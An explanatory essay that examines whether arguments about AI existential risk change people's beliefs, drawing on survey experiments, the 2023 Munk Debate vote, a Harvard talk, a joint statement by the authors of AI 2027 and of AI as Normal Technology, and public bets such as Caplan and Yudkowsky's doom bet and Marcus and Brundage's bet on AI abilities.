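Field tested whether a short reading changed AI experts' beliefs, in the same survey that found many of them unfamiliar with the main safety arguments. Each expert rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after the reading. Each was randomly assigned one of four texts: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies, a dramatic scenario about the near future, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

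The experts became very slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming scenario raised concern no more than the magazine article did. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result is still some evidence against the view that experts are skeptical mainly because they haven't seen the arguments, since many of these experts hadn't and reading one made little difference.

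### Ten arguments and a paragraph about music

In 2024, AI Impacts tested the arguments from its guide, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, on the American public. Its write-up, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, describes four informal polls of about 570 people, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the probability again.

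In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. If those shares apply to all 500 participants, about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. A split this uneven would happen about one time in 17 if the arguments had no effect.

In an earlier poll of 40 people, by contrast, 21 lowered their estimates and only seven raised them, although many called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts eventually concluded that a list of counterarguments printed under each argument had caused the drop, since estimates rose overall in two later polls without the list. This is a problem for a contest like the one in 2022, because an argument could do well when tested on its own and still leave people less worried once they had read the usual replies.

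The main poll also included a fake argument. It was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It was among the three worst arguments at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, so their ratings evidently did not track how good an argument was. The ratings also did not always match how people changed their estimates. One participant gave an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

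People who entered their estimates with a slider changed them more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Many apparent changes of mind may therefore have been imprecise use of the slider.

The least effective argument was that many experts take the risk seriously, although campaigners often use it. A commenter suggested that the argument may have reassured many participants, because it gave 5% as an example of an expert's estimate and the median participant had started at 11%. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking is rough.

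### A longer text, and a different measure

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people much more to read. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it, and among 718 Americans it made little difference. To check that a single reading session could change views at all, they gave another 97 people excerpts from three articles about AI catastrophes.

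These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers report each result as a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The readers' answers were about 147,000 times as likely if their opinion of AI's effect on society had changed as if it had not. For confidence in safety testing, the factor was 37. But the result was inconclusive for the belief that people might lose control of AI, which is the belief closest to the dispute between the concerned and the skeptics.

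The result on safety testing is also weaker than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading to avoid repetition. If the second set happened to draw more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. The question about AI's overall effect was a single item, so it doesn't have this problem.

Other studies have tested which worries move the public most. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports a similar pattern in a study of more than 10,000 people. Stories about future catastrophe raised concern, but people remained more worried about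 present harms. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still care more about their job, so these results show more about what people will act on than about what they think is true.

### The Munk Debate and its missing votes

The best-known public vote on AI risk took place at the Munk Debates in Toronto on June 22, 2023. In this series, the side that gains more audience votes during the debate wins. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

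Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, with a swing of three percentage points against the motion. That implies a final vote of about 64% to 36%, so most of the audience still agreed with the motion.

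Early accounts disagree on the size of the gain. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, put it at four points, and another account put the final vote at 61% to 39%, a gain of six. The voting system apparently failed at the end of the evening, and the organizers collected the second vote by email. It is unclear how many people replied. Even with a random sample of 500 replies, the final percentage could easily have been off by four points. People with strong feelings about the debate were probably more likely to reply, so the sample would not have been random.

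Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, which does not follow from the result. A swing is the difference between the share of people who switched to one side and the share who switched to the other. If 13% of the audience had switched to the skeptical side and 10% had switched away from it, the swing would be three points, although 23% had changed sides. The organizers would have had to match each person's two votes to know how many people switched.

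### One evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares did match people's answers in their study of Soares' talk at Harvard. Attendees who had known less about the arguments raised their estimates more.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
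| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so a starting point near the top of the scale does not explain why the experts' estimates held steady. The correlation between familiarity and the size of the change was −0.38, which is unlikely to be chance in a sample of 89. The fall among experts could easily be chance, since it comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of Kestin's counterargument that systems trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values.

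The headline rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, overstates the change. Attendees chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Two features of the survey could have exaggerated the pattern. Attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Those who had just heard several surprising arguments may have rated it too low, and those who had heard nothing surprising may have rated it too high. This alone would link low familiarity to large changes. Also, 40 people answered the first survey but could not be matched to a second. If unimpressed attendees were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the measured average change is too high.

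The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs. But their confidence could equally have risen because a good speaker made an unfamiliar subject feel simple.

### Compared with what?

The Munk audience and the Harvard audience, which came to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had both chosen to attend. We therefore can't infer from either result how much the same arguments would move people who would not have come.

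Both events also lacked a control group. People who answer the same question twice within an hour or so may change their answer because they have thought about it more or can guess what the organizer hopes to hear. The paragraph about music shows why a comparison is useful. Without it, AI Impacts might have taken a middling score for "compelling" as evidence that an argument was good. At Harvard, the organizers could have had half the audience hear a skeptic first and surveyed everyone between the talks. If newcomers had moved just as far toward the skeptic, the study would have been measuring the effect of a good speaker rather than the strength of the case.

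There is weak evidence that something like this happens. Estimates rose at Harvard, where Soares could answer each counterargument. They fell in the AI Impacts poll that printed the counterarguments last, and agreement fell slightly in Toronto, where each side had equal time. The three audiences were too different for a firm conclusion, but the direction of change seems to depend a good deal on who gets to reply. One reader of the AI Impacts results proposed printing a response under each counterargument to see whether estimates would then rise.

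Nobody knows how long the changes lasted, because Field, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares asked their second set of questions right after the reading or event and did not go back to the same people weeks later. People who formed an opinion in an hour may change it again after talking to a friend who disagrees.

Even a lasting change might make people's estimates less accurate. The Harvard event moved people closer to the true risk if that risk is 90%, but further from it if it is 5%. Organizers could get some evidence about whether a talk improves accuracy by adding questions that resolve within a year. Suppose an attendee raises the probability that AI will reach some milestone from 30% to 50%. Their Brier penalty falls from 0.49 to 0.25 if it happens, and rises from 0.09 to 0.25 if it doesn't. The average change in penalty over many people and questions would show whether the talk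 made its audience better at predicting AI or just more alarmed. It would still be weak evidence about the long-run risk, since accuracy on short-range questions barely correlated with long-run views in the 2022 tournament.

### Newcomers and people with settled views

Two-thirds of the public in the main AI Impacts poll didn't change their views, so the results don't simply show that the public is persuadable and experts are not. Those respondents had read a single short argument, whereas the newcomers at Harvard had spent an hour on the subject. Newcomers seem to move when they get a lot of material that is wholly or mostly one-sided. The experts in the 2023 collaboration spent eight weeks with the other side's arguments and moved little.

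Part of the difference between newcomers and experts is what we would expect if both were reasonable. If each person's estimate is the average of the probabilities suggested by the arguments they have heard, a newcomer who has heard two arguments averaging 50% should move to about 63% after hearing one that suggests 90%. An expert who has already heard 50 arguments with the same average should move only to about 51%.

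That can't be the full explanation, because many of the experts in Field's survey were new to these particular arguments and still did not measurably change their views. They already had a general picture of how AI works and how technology develops, and they could use it to judge an argument they had never seen. One of them dismissed a reading for extrapolating from past trends, because the same logic applied to computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Someone with that objection needs evidence about whether this particular trend will continue, which no entry in the 2022 contest could have provided in 25 words.

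The contest's arguments were therefore most likely to persuade busy policymakers with no settled view of AI, who are also least able to tell whether a persuasive argument is a good one.

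## Joint statements and bets between named opponents

Most people in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration argued under usernames or aliases, so outsiders could not hold them to what they said. A few prominent opponents have used their own names, either to publish a list of what they agree on or to bet against each other.

### A list of agreements

Two rival views of AI's future came out in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and others, AI automates programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compared AI to electricity and the internet.

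In a public debate between the two sides that May, Lifland and Kapoor agreed that governments should make AI's abilities more transparent and prepare for shocks to employment, according to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. In July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who also attended, then drafted a joint essay, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published the essay that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It contains 11 points of agreement, and the table lists the main ones.

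| What they agreed on | What they still disputed |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and would stop being one if strong AGI arrived within a decade | Whether it will arrive that soon |
| AI may match human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much a benchmark score reveals about real work |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Whether fixing this will take five to ten years or much longer |
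| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether it will soon matter more than any earlier technology |
| Alignment is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the only defense | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
| A secret burst of AI progress would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would cause one |

They defined strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. The first row looks a lot like the ideal crux that the 2023 collaboration never found, since the two sides differ only on whether strong AGI will come soon. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon.

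However, the agreement is partly true by definition, because a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything could hardly be normal. It also leaves open how dangerous strong AGI would be.

Some of the other agreements depend on cautious wording. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of mastering the benchmarks by 2028 and someone who gives it 95% can both sign a statement that this is possible.

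### How the agreements looked a year later

The deadline for the benchmark prediction is still a year or two away. The prediction was daring because the co-authors thought a single AI system might outscore the best people even on benchmarks billed as tests of AGI, such as ARC-AGI-3.

Meanwhile, AI has kept failing at surprising tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models able to win olympiad gold could not reliably tell the time. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little sign that AI systems learned from playing the same complex game repeatedly. It is too early to score the prediction about simple tasks, because it runs to the end of 2029 and newer models may already do better.

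The essay's prediction that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029 now looks much less likely to hold. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. One can still defend the prediction because Alpöge was involved and mathematics is not exactly science, but few people would have expected to need that defense so soon.

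The two sides had also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely". At least one of them, Kokotajlo, has since changed his mind. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. That November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that in 2027 an AI company could replace its entire human research staff with AI, unless someone deliberately slows progress. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had given this only an even chance before 2029. This milestone is narrower than strong AGI, but he also puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%.

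An estimate from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, changed their minds. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues estimated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at only about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%.

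METR's estimate is also relevant to the claim that AI is a normal technology for now. The joint essay predicted that automating parts of AI research would speed up the research overall "but not dramatically so", because people would still slow down the remaining parts. The doubling METR estimated is arguably dramatic, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

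Narayanan had not changed his position by July. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference that the normal-technology view is correct unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. He took that possibility seriously but was not "particularly losing sleep over it". He spoke four months before METR's estimate and the Riemann proof.

The six co-authors had said they were still working together on ways to tell which future was coming. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues' *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, a related paper from May 2026, proposes judging AI on long, messy, real-world tasks, but its 18 authors include nobody from *AI 2027*. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, a newsletter post about the same work, points out that an AI agent can fail a benchmark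 just because a website asks it to prove it is human. Open-world evaluations could well settle part of the dispute if the two sides agreed beforehand on how to read the results.

### Can one split the difference?

Two months before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between the two views is surprisingly hard to find, because the views rest on different assumptions about cause and effect. In their view, a better AI model changes society only after a long series of steps. Companies have to turn the model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Each step can only happen so fast, and improving the model doesn't remove the limits that lie outside it.

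Suppose someone accepts that AI will become superintelligent in 2027 but expects hospitals and factories to take 30 years to adopt it. They need to explain why a superintelligence could not speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining views in this way can produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They therefore accept that if their own view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole.

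This also explains why the two sides have trouble debating. Alexander treats self-improving AI as the central question, but Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay barely mentioned it, because they think the outside limits would remain even if AI could improve itself. Evidence that self-improvement is likely would therefore not be enough to persuade them that superintelligence is likely.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had already answered the original essay for the *AI 2027* side. It too called the disagreement "paradigmatic". It mainly argued that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious ones. Hospitals were slow to adopt software that predicts sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. The paper added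 that the users who matter most for an intelligence explosion are the AI companies, which need nobody's permission to use their own models for research.

Doctors' use of AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may try a tool without depending on it. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. The argument about AI companies is better, because very few steps separate a new model from its use there, and METR's estimate suggests that AI has sped up their research. It is still unclear whether faster research would overcome the limits outside the lab.

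Narayanan and Kapoor are right that one can't freely combine the assumptions of both views, but being unsure which view is correct is a consistent middle position. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI research will take off on its own within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that Erdil's 10% to 20% was not so far from Kokotajlo's figure of more than 50%, and that either probability warrants serious planning.

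The two views do make opposite predictions about one nearer-term question, whether AI will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not, because chance accounts for most of the remaining error. The AI Futures Project saw no reason why the limit should be at the human level. The contest results that led Robert de Neufville to withdraw a similar claim favor the AI Futures Project, but they do not quite settle the question, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams of trained forecasters with simple software.

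### What changes when people sign their names

The organizers of the 2022 tournament came to suspect that people change their minds less easily in public. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have nonetheless publicly moved their dates later and then earlier again. Because they signed the joint essay, anyone can see which agreement they abandoned and ask them why.

The essay is much less useful for measuring persuasion. Nobody recorded what the six believed before they began talking. The only numbers for when strong AGI would arrive are the *AI 2027* side's medians, which had moved from 2028, 2031 and 2031 in April 2025 to 2030, 2035 and 2033. This brought that side closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, but it attributed the change to events and improvements to its forecasting model. The AI Futures Project had tried and failed to get a comparable forecast from Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such forecasts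 are meaningful only within the other side's view.

The six co-authors were also free to choose their topics, so a long list of agreements reveals little about how much they still disagree. A tournament's organizers would have asked each of them for the probability of extinction by 2100, but the joint essay gives no such figure. The AI Futures Project had earlier called its opponents "maybe 75% allies", though the two sides disagree about whether superintelligence is coming at all.

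Choosing their own topics did help with policy. The six agreed that AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should check the companies' systems, that whistleblowers need better protection and that governments need more expertise. None of this depends on when strong AGI arrives. Legislators may find these agreements more useful than median forecasts from two anonymous groups, because people known for opposing each other have endorsed the same measures.

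### Paying the pessimist first

A bet must specify odds, which a joint statement can leave out. But no one could collect on an ordinary bet that the world will end. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist pays back a larger amount if the world survives.

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of AI catastrophe, that AI without human values would not end the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface that day (Caplan 2017).

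To find the break-even probability, let *p* be the chance that the world ends and *r* the yearly interest rate after inflation. Yudkowsky comes out even on average if what he expects to repay equals what $100 would have grown to in 13 years:

200 × (1 − *p*) = 100 × (1 + *r*)¹³

| Real interest rate | Value of $100 after 13 years | Break-even probability of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
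| 3% | $147 | 27% |
| 5.5% | $201 | about 0% |

Without interest, the bet favors Yudkowsky only if he puts the chance of doom above 50%. At 3% interest, that threshold falls to 27%. At 5.5%, he would break even with no chance of doom, which is why Caplan called it mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that level.

Even the 27% figure isn't a measure of what Yudkowsky believed. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the world ended either. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would have owed $147 in 2030 instead of $200. The bank loan would have been better for him however likely he thought doom was, so he must have had another reason to bet.

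Yudkowsky warned readers that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily represent a strong view of his. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won every public bet he made, so Yudkowsky wanted Caplan to bet on the world's survival. Ted Sanders, a commenter, thought the most important uncertainty was whether both men would remember to settle the bet.

In Caplan's second bet of this kind, he paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500 plus inflation if the world survives to the same date (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Doubling the money in less than four years implies an interest rate of at least 19% a year, far more than most people pay to borrow. At 3% interest, Colbourn needs to give doom at least about a 44% chance to break even. This bet is more informative than the first because it is harder to explain as a convenient loan,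 though $500 is still a small price for making a point in public.

Caplan thinks AI pessimists should borrow heavily to enjoy the last years, and said he had never met one who claimed to be doing so. Chow and colleagues had earlier applied the same argument to whole markets. But someone who gives doom a 30% chance also sees a 70% chance of having to repay the loan, and may prefer to spend the money on preventing the catastrophe.

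### Bets on what AI can do

Bets on AI's abilities avoid these problems because both sides expect to be around to collect. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by then. Gary Marcus is a scientist and a prominent skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage had recently left OpenAI. The tasks have three levels of difficulty:

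- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, follow a new novel, write accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learn a new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- **The very best people:** write Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help, and convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

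If AI reaches eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs a 20/22, or 91%, chance of winning to break even. Early on, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%.

The bet is less costly than it sounds, because each man promised to donate his own stake whoever wins. The result affects only the choice of charity, so it matters little if each thinks well of the other's choice. The odds still show how confident Brundage was willing to appear, but they reveal little about Marcus's confidence, since he would have had good reason to accept if he put Brundage's chance of winning anywhere below 91%.

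In September 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero" (*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, 2026). He has a stake in that count, and the judges will not rule until the bet ends. In November 2026, the Riemann proof showed that AI can write enormous computer-checkable proofs. Converting existing proofs to that form is a different test, because AI must succeed on all 20 papers in a sample, but it now looks within reach. Epoch AI's board game result is a bad sign for the video game task, at least for the models Epoch AI tested.

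Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two tasks, so it must succeed on at least one of the three that the bet ties to a famous prize. The Riemann proof is the obvious candidate. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and whether Alpöge's part amounted to "little or no human involvement". The result may depend on these judgments as much as on AI's abilities.

Marcus also says he twice offered to bet Elon Musk a million dollars against Musk's predictions of superhuman AI and never got an answer. Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he doubts his predictions, since a million dollars would make no difference to him.

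### Have any bettors become more or less worried?

Several bettors have changed their minds about what AI can do. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that by the end of 2025 AI would reach at most one of a list of milestones, which included a robot that can reliably wash dishes. Well before the deadline, one of the two wrote in the comments on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that they would very probably lose.

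Views of the danger have been much more stable. Caplan accepts that AI has improved much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but still says he scoffs at the idea that it will cause human extinction. Yudkowsky underestimated AI in one of his 2016 bets, that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and losing did not reassure him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him calling the proof the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". None of the bettors here seems to have publicly revised a view of the risk because of a bet.

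That is partly because the doom bets don't end until 2030, and partly because most of the other bets were never about risk. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that deliberately avoids the question of risk. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even at a probability of one in six, but he could win because AI makes everyone rich or because it ruins them. Marcus and Brundage likewise disagree about whether rapid progress will happen, but both worry about it.

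A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post described a bet that is more directly about risk. The commenter said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that does not share human values and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky can expect to profit if he thinks that outcome has less than a 1% chance. But he could think it unlikely either because such an AI would kill everyone or because nobody will build one soon.

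A refund could separate the two reasons. Yudkowsky would return the $10 with interest if no superintelligence appeared by an agreed date, so the price would depend only on whether people would survive one. The two sides would still need a way to tell whether an AI shared human values. Many people would take everyone's survival as evidence that it did, and Yudkowsky could then argue that he owed nothing.
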